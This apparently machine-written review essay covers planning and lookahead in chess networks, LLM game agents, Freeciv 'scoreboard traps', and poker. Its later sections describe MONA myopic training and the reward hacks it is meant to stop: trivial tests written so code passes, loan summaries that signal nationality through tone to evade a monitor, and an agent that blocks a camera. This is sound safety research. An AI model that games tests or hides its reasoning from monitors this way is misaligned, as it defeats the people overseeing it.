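The square where the piece would land on the third ply was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first ply, had an average effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to only about 37%.

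They also found a component that carries information from the third-ply square back to the square of the first move. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million like it, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple model to predict the third-ply landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when trained on a network with random weights.

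Together, these results are good evidence that Leela represents its own next move before choosing the current one, and that this affects its choice. They cover only difficult puzzles that Leela solves, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

The evidence about the opponent's reply is much weaker. Replacing the numbers on the reply's landing square didn't have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter. In 83% of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. They also point out that making the network overlook the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse. This limits what the method can show about counterplay, because a player who overlooks a good reply becomes more confident in the move.

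Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines of play in the same network. The fifth ply affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Cruz could still recover some information about the seventh ply, but with low accuracy, and concluded that this was near the network's limit. The strength of the effect varied greatly with the type of position.

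The network also seems to consider more than one line. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. But the opponent's moves again showed no significant direct effect when they landed on squares not shared with other moves. These moves could still be recovered from the network's numbers, but it remains unclear whether or how the network uses that information.

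### Solutions that the network finds and discards

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. They call these forgotten puzzles.

One of the network's many layers might favour the right move by chance. To guard against this, Sandmann and colleagues chose 8,648 difficult forgotten puzzles in which the network also gave the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been played. They then repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues. The third-ply square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could again recover the later move. The network appeared to be looking ahead, but this didn't determine the move it chose.

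In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network discarded the solution, that solution involved a sacrifice. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and the network replaced them with quiet moves 68.3% of the time. Nearly half of the discarded solutions led to checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the player.

A separate output of the same network estimates who is winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, so a one-ply search comparing just those two positions would have corrected the choice.

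Sandmann and colleagues traced the problem to a preference for safe play in the last layers. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this preference, the network chose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is causal evidence for their explanation, though it leaves more than a quarter of the cases unexplained. The preference is probably useful in most positions, since most sacrifices in chess are bad.

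The network's mistake is almost the opposite of Grab, because the network rejects an immediate loss that would win the game. The mistake also resembles the human habit of abandoning a line after a large loss, but the network appears to have followed the line further before rejecting it.

### Knowing the opponent and acting on it

Language models can also fail to use what they have worked out about another player. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what can be inferred about an opponent from a model's internal numbers, what the model answers when asked about the opponent, and what it does. Versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss played a word game with a hidden impostor, an extended form of Kuhn poker, and simple repeated games with two actions, A and B.

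In the repeated games, the opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to estimate from earlier rounds. The researchers trained a simple probe to estimate this probability from the model's internal activations. Its estimates were more accurate than the model's own answers. The same was true for three of the four other hidden facts they tested across the games.

They then calculated the best response to each estimate. Suppose action A yields 8 if the opponent also plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always yields 5. If a model estimates a 70% chance that the opponent will play B, its best response is B, because A would yield only 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 on average.

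Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and the best possible result. Playing the best response to its internal estimate would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement and earned more than Llama's own play in about 95% of games. The model thus had nearly all the information it needed but often didn't act on it. The calculation doesn't depend on having found the exact numbers the model uses, since it shows only that the information was there.

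One cause was Llama's preference for the label A. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Changing the order of the options didn't remove the preference, so it was for the letter itself, not its position.

The best-response comparison treats the opponent's moves as fixed, as external regret does, which was correct here because the opponents never reacted. But the standard prompt stated that players may adapt, and a model that gave up some immediate reward to influence an opponent it expected to react would have scored badly. The preference for the letter A shows that at least some of the loss did not come from such a plan.

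Sobotka and colleagues also altered the internal estimate directly. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt affected their choices more but didn't consistently increase their payoffs, so the models needed more than access to the estimate to act well.

A model could also play well without an accurate belief about its opponent. In one version of the repeated games, the model had to work out which of two kinds of opponent it faced from their payoffs alone. The opponent's kind was harder to recover from the models in this version than in a simpler one, but Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time. Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first deciding which kind it faced.

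In longer games, the models adjusted their internal estimates by about the right amount in early rounds but too little in later ones. They also kept the opponent's first and latest moves in a more readable form than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they didn't test such an opponent.

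Newer models did better in some of these tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, gave more accurate estimates of their opponents in almost all cases and showed little preference for particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason first, showed almost no gap between its stated beliefs and its actions when it had two actions to choose from. A best response to its stated belief would have earned more in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions.

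## Long tasks in which the current score misleads

In four-in-a-row and in chess puzzles, a mistake usually does harm within a few moves. In longer tasks the harm may not appear until dozens of turns later, and until then the agent may have only a running score to judge its position by. If that score is higher for the worse position, an agent that relies on it has a faulty evaluation function, and looking a few steps further ahead helps little.

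### Scoreboard traps

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Sid Meier's Civilization. Four players each build a civilisation over 120 turns by founding cities, researching technologies, and negotiating with or fighting the others. A scoreboard shows each player's running score, which counts citizens, technologies and wonders, among other things. Investing can hold this score down. In the main ruleset, for example, creating a band of settlers takes two citizens from a city, and the settlers' new city needs time to grow.

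A scoreboard trap is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. If s⁺ is the position that is ahead now, s⁻ is the other one, and Y(s) is the final score that position s leads to, the pair is a trap when

Score(s⁺) > Score(s⁻) and Y(s⁺) < Y(s⁻)

Y isn't visible on the board, so Liu and colleagues estimated it with their software, CivHarness, which saves a position and plays the game from there to the end eight times. Freeciv's built-in computer players control every civilisation in these continuations, and Y(s) is the player's average final score across them. Liu and colleagues compared positions from different games, at most ten turns apart, and dropped pairs whose averages differed by less than twice the standard error because they couldn't be ordered reliably.

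In Freeciv's main ruleset, 26% of the remaining pairs were traps, compared with 27% in an older ruleset. The paper then applied the same method to seven other games, using a number visible to the player in each one.

| Game | Visible score | Who played the replays | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | Weak tree search, 10% random moves | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | Greedy programs | 14% |
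| Chess | Material | Stockfish with deliberate errors | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points | Random players | 18% |
| Freeciv | Scoreboard | Built-in players | 26% |
| 2048 | Score | Greedy program, 10% random moves | 31% |
| Go, 9×9 board | Area | Weak tree search, 10% random moves | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | Two-ply search with some randomness | 68% |

If the player who is ahead got the better result 50% of the time, the score would predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. In Othello it does worse, because the player with more discs usually ends up with the worse result. This fits the Othello games described earlier, in which flipping the most discs left a player short of moves.

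Traps are most common early in a Freeciv game, falling from 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the turns to 8% in the last tenth. Part of this fall is automatic, since most of a player's score at turn 110 still counts at turn 120. In Go, the rate peaks at 58% near the middle of the game.

Longer games may also make the score less reliable. In a separate set of Freeciv games, the trap rate rose from 30% in 60-turn games to 54% in 80-turn games. But there were only ten games of each length, and the 120-turn games in the main study had a rate of 26%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

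Comparing games with different starts mixes the effects of good decisions with those of a good starting place. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared games that their own agents had played from the same saved start, matching them at the same turn. Between turns 30 and 69, about a fifth of these pairs were traps. Among pairs with different starts, the rate was 11% up to turn 49 and 4% after that. A rich starting place raises both the current and the final score, which makes the current score look more reliable than it is. The same-start figure matters more for planning, because an agent choosing a move compares futures that begin from one position.

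### What the replays can miss

The replays show how good a position is for the players who took part in them. If those players are weak, the replays may not reveal a trap that depends on one accurate reply.

In the made-up game, Grab leads Consolidate on the current score. Replays with random opponents would also put Grab ahead, so they would not reveal a trap. Against an opponent who plays the best reply, Consolidate comes out ahead, so the pair is a trap. The Hearts replays used random players throughout, and several of the others mixed in random moves. Freeciv's built-in players don't choose at random, but stronger opponents might exploit positions that these players don't. Weak play can also make a position look worse than it is, because a weak player may waste an investment that a strong one would use well. The published rates are therefore good evidence that visible scores often mislead,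 but they would probably change with better players.

### Language models follow the score

Liu and colleagues gave five recent OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, written descriptions of pairs of Freeciv positions and asked which position in each pair would lead to the better outcome. The models chose correctly in 26% to 34% of trap pairs, where the visible score was misleading, compared with 77% to 82% of other pairs. With a warning in the prompt that the visible score could mislead, the five OpenAI models' accuracy on trap pairs rose only to between 32% and 38%.

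Trap pairs were selected because the current score misleads, so accuracy below 50% on them is less bad than it sounds. A judge that always picked the higher score would get every trap pair wrong and every other pair right, which means 74% accuracy overall if 26% of pairs are traps. With the same mix, GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy would be about 69%, so its use of the rest of the description made it slightly less accurate than going by the score alone.

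In a similar test on Othello, with a partly different set of models, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% of traps but only 49% of other pairs. It seems to have leaned towards the player with fewer discs, in line with common advice to keep fewer discs early in the game. In chess, four of the five models scored below 50% on traps. A model may avoid being misled by the score when it has learned a better rule for that game, but a general warning doesn't provide such a rule.

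### A judge trained on replayed games

To correct the error, Liu and colleagues trained a judge called CivTelescope by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 10,800 pairs of positions. They used the final scores from replays and from their agents' own games as the right answers. The judge receives each player's score, along with the evaluated player's gold, technologies, cities and units. It compares each pair in both orders because language models can favour whichever option comes first.

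CivTelescope was right on 77.5% of trap pairs and 87.8% of other pairs from games it had not seen in training. It had therefore not simply learned to reverse the scoreboard. It was right on traps about 2.3 times as often as GPT-6 Astra, the best of the untrained models. (The paper lists this as "1.26 times more accurate", which counts only the excess.)

Two further tests help explain the improvement. In the first, two judges were trained on the same 3,592 pairs, one using the replayed outcomes and the other using GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions about which position was better. The judge trained on outcomes scored 61% on traps, while the other scored 39%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's own 33%. Only the source of the answers differed, so this is strong evidence that a judge trained on opinions learns the mistakes in them.

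The second test varied what the judge could read. The judge's accuracy on traps was still 69% with the score numbers hidden, but 11% when it saw only those numbers. Most of the information that identifies a trap is therefore in the rest of the position.

The judge did less well under the older ruleset, which it had not seen in training. It got 59% of traps right, against 49% for GPT-6 Astra, though the test was too small to establish a difference between them. The judge had learned something about Freeciv in general, but much of its skill seems specific to the rules it trained on.

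### Turning preferences into a reward

A judge that only compares positions can't directly measure how good an agent's last move was. Liu and colleagues solve this with a small reference set of positions whose final scores they know. The judge estimates the probability that the new position, s, would beat each reference position. The average of these probabilities, w, gives the rank of s within the reference set, and the value of s, written Φ(s), is the final score at that rank.

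Suppose the four reference positions ended with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives s chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of beating them. The average chance is 0.6, so Φ(s) is the value six-tenths of the way along the sorted scores, which falls between 20 and 30, at 28. The researchers rebuild the reference set from recent games as the agent improves, because every new position would eventually rank at the top of a fixed set.

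During training, the agent learns from changes in Φ. The credit for its decision at step t is

Aₜ = Σ λᵏ⁻ᵗ [Φ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] + λᵀ⁻ᵗ [R − Φ(s_T)]

where the sum runs from k = t to T − 1, R is the game's actual final score, and λ is 0.9. A move that lowers the scoreboard but raises Φ by 2 earns credit of 2 immediately. The same rise ten decisions later would add only about 0.7 to the credit for that move. Most of the credit thus comes from the next few changes in Φ, which works only if Φ already reflects the distant future. If λ were 1, the changes would cancel and leave R − Φ(sₜ), so the credit would depend on the judge only through a baseline.

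### What the agent gained from it

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, which chose moves without writing out its reasoning. It trained first on the last 20 turns of the game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. Liu and colleagues call this method, when it uses CivTelescope as the reward, CivMarshmallow, after the experiments on whether children will wait for a second marshmallow. They compared the resulting agent with agents that learned from the final score alone or from the running scoreboard. The table shows how much the average final score improved during each phase, over 45 held-out starting positions and three training runs.

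| Reward | Last 20 turns | Last 40 | Last 80 | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Scoreboard | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| CivTelescope | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Scoreboard, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.21 |
| Final score, then CivTelescope | – | – | – | 5.15 |

With 80 turns left, CivTelescope's gain of 8.94 points was 77% above the best alternative's, and it was ahead in all three runs. The scoreboard did worst at that stage, as one would expect while traps are still common. In the last 20 turns, when traps are rare, the scoreboard was the best reward.

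However, each agent carried what it had learned in one phase into the next. In the 40-turn phase, the CivTelescope agent had gained less than the agent trained on final scores, so it may have had more left to learn in the 80-turn phase. Starting all the agents from the same point would settle this.

CivTelescope predicted the final score poorly in the opening. Between turns 10 and 29, its values had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with that score, compared with about 0.35 for the scoreboard. The two mixed rewards in the table therefore start with another signal and switch to CivTelescope around turn 35. They produced the largest gains in the full game, but these were only slightly larger than the scoreboard's gain of 4.87.

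The final scores were even closer. After all four phases, the agent trained on the scoreboard averaged 23.29 points, the one trained on final scores 23.21, and the one trained on the better mixed reward 23.35. The agent trained on CivTelescope alone averaged 21.30, and opponents destroyed its civilisation in 9.7% of games, compared with about 4% for the agents trained on the other two single rewards. All four scored far higher than the untrained model (7.38) and the best prompting-based agent (13.23). The judge detects traps that other models miss, but this did not make the trained agent noticeably stronger over the full game.

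The scoreboard also remained the better predictor overall. In the agents' own full-length games, its rank correlation with the final score was higher than the judge's at every stage. Liu and colleagues point out that the judge added most to the scoreboard in the 80-turn phase, where it explained a further 24% to 26% of the variation in final scores. That may be why the judge helped in that phase and not in others.

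### Myopic traps without an opponent

In Freeciv, a position can turn out badly because an investment failed or because a neighbour attacked. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, the source of the earlier proofs about greedy choice, also reports experiments without an opponent. The agent answers questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a database in which links such as "born in" connect people, places and things. It starts at an item named in the question and follows one link at a time towards the answer. The links never change, and the researchers made sure each graph contained a path to the answer.

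The researchers identified myopic traps from the graph itself, before running any agent. For each question, they gave every possible first step the same local score that a step-by-step agent uses, then checked how far each step left the agent from the answer. A first step counts as a trap if it is among the highest scoring but makes the answer unreachable or much further away than another step would. They kept only questions that also offered a good first step, so no agent was bound to fail.

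The comparison covered four methods. The single-step agent takes the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths. Lookahead follows each option for two steps and adds up the same local scores. FLARE searches further and judges whole paths. Accuracy below is an average over three sets of questions, two agent designs and four language models.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Reached the answer after a first error | Accuracy |
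|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The lookahead row gives the clearest evidence about the effect of the planning horizon. That agent uses the same score as the single-step agent but includes one more step, and it fell into fewer than half as many traps. Accuracy dropped for every method as questions needed more steps, but it dropped more slowly for lookahead than for the single-step agent and beam search, which both declined quickly.

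The researchers chose the agent's first step for it to test whether that step decides the outcome. After a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, which suggests that most of the difference between them arises at the start. After a trap, all of them failed, but this result is less informative because many traps cut the agent off from the answer, making failure close to guaranteed.

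Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent but still answered more questions, so avoiding a bad first step can't be all that matters. It recovered from errors about twice as often, perhaps because it still had other paths to return to.

### How FLARE looks ahead

FLARE is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses a language model to propose and judge moves. At each decision it does the following:

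1. The model proposes up to eight links worth exploring.
2. The search simulates 16 paths, each up to three steps long, and favours links that have led to good paths so far.
3. The model compares whole paths with one another and scores them.
4. The search averages these scores back to the first link of each path.
5. The agent follows the best link, then starts again from the new position.

With FLARE, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters beat the much larger GPT-4o choosing step by step in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. But FLARE both looks further ahead and judges whole paths instead of scoring single steps, so either change could explain its lead over two-step lookahead.

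FLARE's search uses many more tokens (the word fragments that language models process) than a single choice does. With the smallest model, it used about 21,000 tokens to reach an average accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 64.1% for the single-step agent. FLARE reduces token use by limiting the proposed links and by reusing the score of an earlier path when a new one is nearly identical. Without the limit, it needed 61,000 tokens to reach about the same accuracy, and without the reuse it used 34,000.

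*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also reports a test in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks and some reasonable-looking actions make the task impossible to finish. An agent that chose step by step completed 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A model that was trained with reinforcement learning and reasoned before acting reached 77.4%. The test had 200 tasks, too few to distinguish those two results, so it gives little support to the paper's claim that training can't replace search when the agent chooses an action.

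### Moves in poker that lose now and gain later

Some moves look bad on the immediate score but turn out well. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) counted such moves in six-player Texas Hold'em. They define a strategic sacrifice as an action that is expected to lose money under a shallow evaluation but has a positive return in the long run.

The paper's own agent, ISO-LLM, is a small language model that first learned to imitate expert players and was then trained using a reward model that predicts the long-run value of each action. The paper compares it with the imitation-only version and with agents based on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and CFR, which approximates equilibrium play. It measures long-term return in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands.

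| Agent | Moves that looked losing | Share of those that gained later | Sacrifices among all moves | Long-term return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-LLM | 12.8% | 61.0% | 7.8% | +15.8 |
| PPO | 5.6% | 44.5% | 2.5% | +5.6 |
| Imitation only | 4.1% | 48.0% | 2.0% | +3.1 |
| CFR | 2.2% | 50.5% | 1.1% | +1.2 |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. Xia and colleagues also report a "strategic sacrifice rate" of 15.2%, but that figure is for competitive Pokémon battles, not poker.

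ISO-LLM made more moves that looked like losing ones, and a larger share of them paid off. The PPO agent had the highest win rate, 25% against ISO-LLM's 22%, but earned about a third as much. It made money in small pots and lost it in the largest ones, so anyone choosing by win rate would have picked a less profitable agent than ISO-LLM.

The sacrifice count is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. In poker, players often gain by luck after a bad move, and for the other three agents, moves that looked like losses were followed by gains about half the time. The count also depends on the shallow evaluator, because a poor one will label many sound moves as losses. Replaying the same hand many times with and without the move, as Liu and colleagues do with Freeciv positions, would show whether the sacrifice caused the gain.

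The returns are also noisy. When ISO-LLM played against five copies of itself, its true average had to be about zero, since players can win only what the others lose. The reported figure was +1.5, larger than the CFR agent's return.

### Telling delay from counterplay

A current score can mislead for two reasons. A move's benefit may take time to appear, as when a city grows, or an opponent's replies may undo a lead. In either case, the position with the higher score ends up worse, so a trap rate alone can't distinguish the two causes.

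Delay alone can make the current score misleading, as it does in the knowledge graph tasks and the puzzle 2048, which have no opponent. The trap rate in 2048 is 31%, higher than in chess or Catan. But some poker gains depend entirely on the opponent's reply. In one example from Xia and colleagues, ISO-LLM holds three aces and checks instead of betting. A bet would probably win a small pot at once by making the opponent fold. The check earns more only if the opponent later bets or calls.

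In a game where both causes are possible, a researcher can keep the two positions fixed and change the opponents. Suppose "Spend" gives an agent 3 points now and "Invest" gives it nothing now but 10 points later, whatever anyone else does. Comparing this pair with the made-up game gives a different pattern:

| Pair | Score now | Result if opponents do nothing | Result if opponents reply well | Cause of the trap |
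|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend, Invest | 3, 0 | 3, 10 | 3, 10 | Delay |
| Grab, Consolidate | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | −5, −1 | Counterplay |

If the order is already reversed with passive opponents, delay is enough to cause the trap. If it reverses only when the opponents respond, the cause is counterplay. CivHarness could support this test because it can restart a saved position and control the opponents' difficulty. Liu and colleagues report Freeciv trap rates only for games against opponents on "normal" difficulty. Their same-start pairs remove the luck of the map, but the opponents respond in both games, so the pairs can't separate the effect of delay from that of counterplay.

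Two other studies changed the opponents but didn't measure misleading scores. Xia and colleagues found that ISO-LLM's return ranged from +18.6 against five PPO agents to +12.4 when two CFR agents replaced two of them, but they didn't report how the success of its sacrifices changed. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, tested an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II against five styles of built-in opponent. At the harder of two difficulty levels, it won three of eight games against one style and one of eight against each of two others, including one that attacks early.

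A stricter test would keep the opponents' recorded moves and change only the agent's. The difference between that result and the result of a replay in which the opponents can respond would measure the effect of their replies, much as the gap between external and policy regret does. In a game like Freeciv, this would work only for a short stretch, because recorded moves soon stop making sense, such as an attack on a city the agent never built in the replay.

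## Training experiments that keep the horizon short on purpose

An agent that learns to plan many steps ahead can also learn to get reward in ways its overseers would reject. For example, it might use its early moves to disable a sensor or set itself an easy test, then collect the reward later. Some researchers therefore shorten the horizon as a safeguard, rather than to compensate for an inaccurate model. If later consequences never affect its reward, the agent has less reason to make those early moves.

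Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it multi-step when it requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. They designed their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), to prevent only multi-step reward hacking.

### How MONA works

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises, on average,

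r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA trains it to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards don't appear at all, as if γ were 0, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. For a neural network, training works like this:

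1. The agent plays through whole episodes.
2. The training program cuts each episode into single steps.
3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step.
4. It updates the agent as if each step were a complete episode, so a reward at step five can't reinforce the choice made at step four.

The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model. It can take a long time over each judgement, but it must not base its approval on what the action led to.

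If the approval equals the value of playing perfectly from the next state on, the sum of immediate reward and approval is Q\*, the optimal action value, and the agent plays perfectly without planning. If the approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, so it can do better than an agent that only imitates.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. In their framework, an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and thereby affect a reward it is trained on. An ordinary agent has this incentive for every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has it only for the current step, which includes the approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a later hack, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer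 about what it is doing now.

### Three test environments

In each environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback and changed only how far rewards travelled back through the episode.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality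 tests.

The model was already too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers had told it that it was a bad programmer. Without that prompt, the model still learned the hack under ordinary training but learned nothing new under MONA.

The second environment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether their income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

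The ordinary agent scored above 0.4, although its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described almost identical finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whose label in the data was "accept", and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

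The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

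The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors it could still perform well without hacking at some horizon. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that initially used it every time, so it does more than steer exploration away from the hack.

MONA lowered the agent's reward in all three environments, but the designers didn't want the agent to earn the reward it lost. The experiments therefore don't measure how much reward the agent would lose in a task where a surprising long plan is a good one. In Camera Dropbox, the overseer also had a lot of help, because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended.

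### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tried another source of approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the reward it received was used as the approval for that summary. The hack returned even though the agent was still trained on one step at a time. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the right nationality.

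They describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes the reward and works backwards from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A judge trained on replayed outcomes, like the one in the Freeciv experiments, would probably bring back some of the risk of ordinary reinforcement learning.

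In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval score was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval computed from the intended policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
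| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row provides little evidence about safety, because the agent fails at nearly everything and rarely gets far enough to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or cause the hack to return.

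### Whether approval brings the long-term incentives back

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. The main objection is that approval good enough to train a capable agent already contains the long-term incentives that the short horizon was supposed to remove. There is a mathematical argument for this. Take any approval function M(s, a) that the agent can't influence, and define a reward

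R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M(s′, a′) available in the next state s′)

M is then the optimal action value for R, so an ordinary agent trained on R would prefer the same actions as a myopic agent trained on M. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an overseer gives a preparatory action an approval of 9 because it allows a final action worth 10. The matching reward for the preparatory action is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An ordinary agent that gets 0 now and 10 for the final action has the same incentive to prepare as a myopic agent that gets an approval of 9 now.

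A MONA agent may earn approval by working out long-term consequences for itself, so training it on a short horizon doesn't necessarily stop it from thinking further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method only removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, and that an agent that acquired long-term aims in some other way could still carry one out.

The overseer's predictions could also reintroduce manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval for loan summaries on a prediction market. Traders notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer then rewards the hack without knowing it exists.

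Defenders of myopic training can answer that the equivalence holds only while the agent can't affect its feedback. If it could corrupt a later reward, ordinary training would give it a reason to work towards doing so, and myopic training would not. They also argue that mistakes in approval do less harm than mistakes in reward. An ordinary agent can exploit an error in the reward through any long plan that reaches it, but a myopic agent gains only if the overseer wrongly approves its next step.

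The experiments partly support both sides. The same feedback produced hacking with a long horizon but not with a short one, so the horizon matters. But the hacking returned when approval closely followed outcomes, and a very capable overseer's predictions might follow them closely too. It seems right to object that the protection depends on what the overseer leaves out.

Myopic training also requires much more of the overseer. In Go, anyone who knows the rules can score a finished game, but approving the right moves takes a strong player. Move 37 in the program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. They recommend the method when people can't trust their own evaluation of outcomes, and in 2025 they considered it unnecessary for existing systems.

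### Training loops that reward patience anyway

A training process can also reward long-term effects without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender could predict clicks better by modeling its readers more accurately or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

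They tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so the environment in effect responds as a tit-for-tat player would. An agent with γ set to 0 should always defect. The designers want this result, because cooperation would mean that the agent was giving up reward now to improve its own future inputs.

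A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still ignored the future, but those that happened to cooperate benefited later, so they were more likely to survive selection.

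An agent can learn to cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its experience was mostly of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. As a result, it estimated that cooperating was about as good as defecting.

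Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely fixed the problem in these small tests, because another learner then benefited from each investment. This method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

These experiments didn't include an overseer's approval, but they point to a weakness in how someone might use MONA. A developer who trained many MONA agents and kept those with the best long-term results would add an outer loop of this kind.

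### An opponent the overseer didn't foresee

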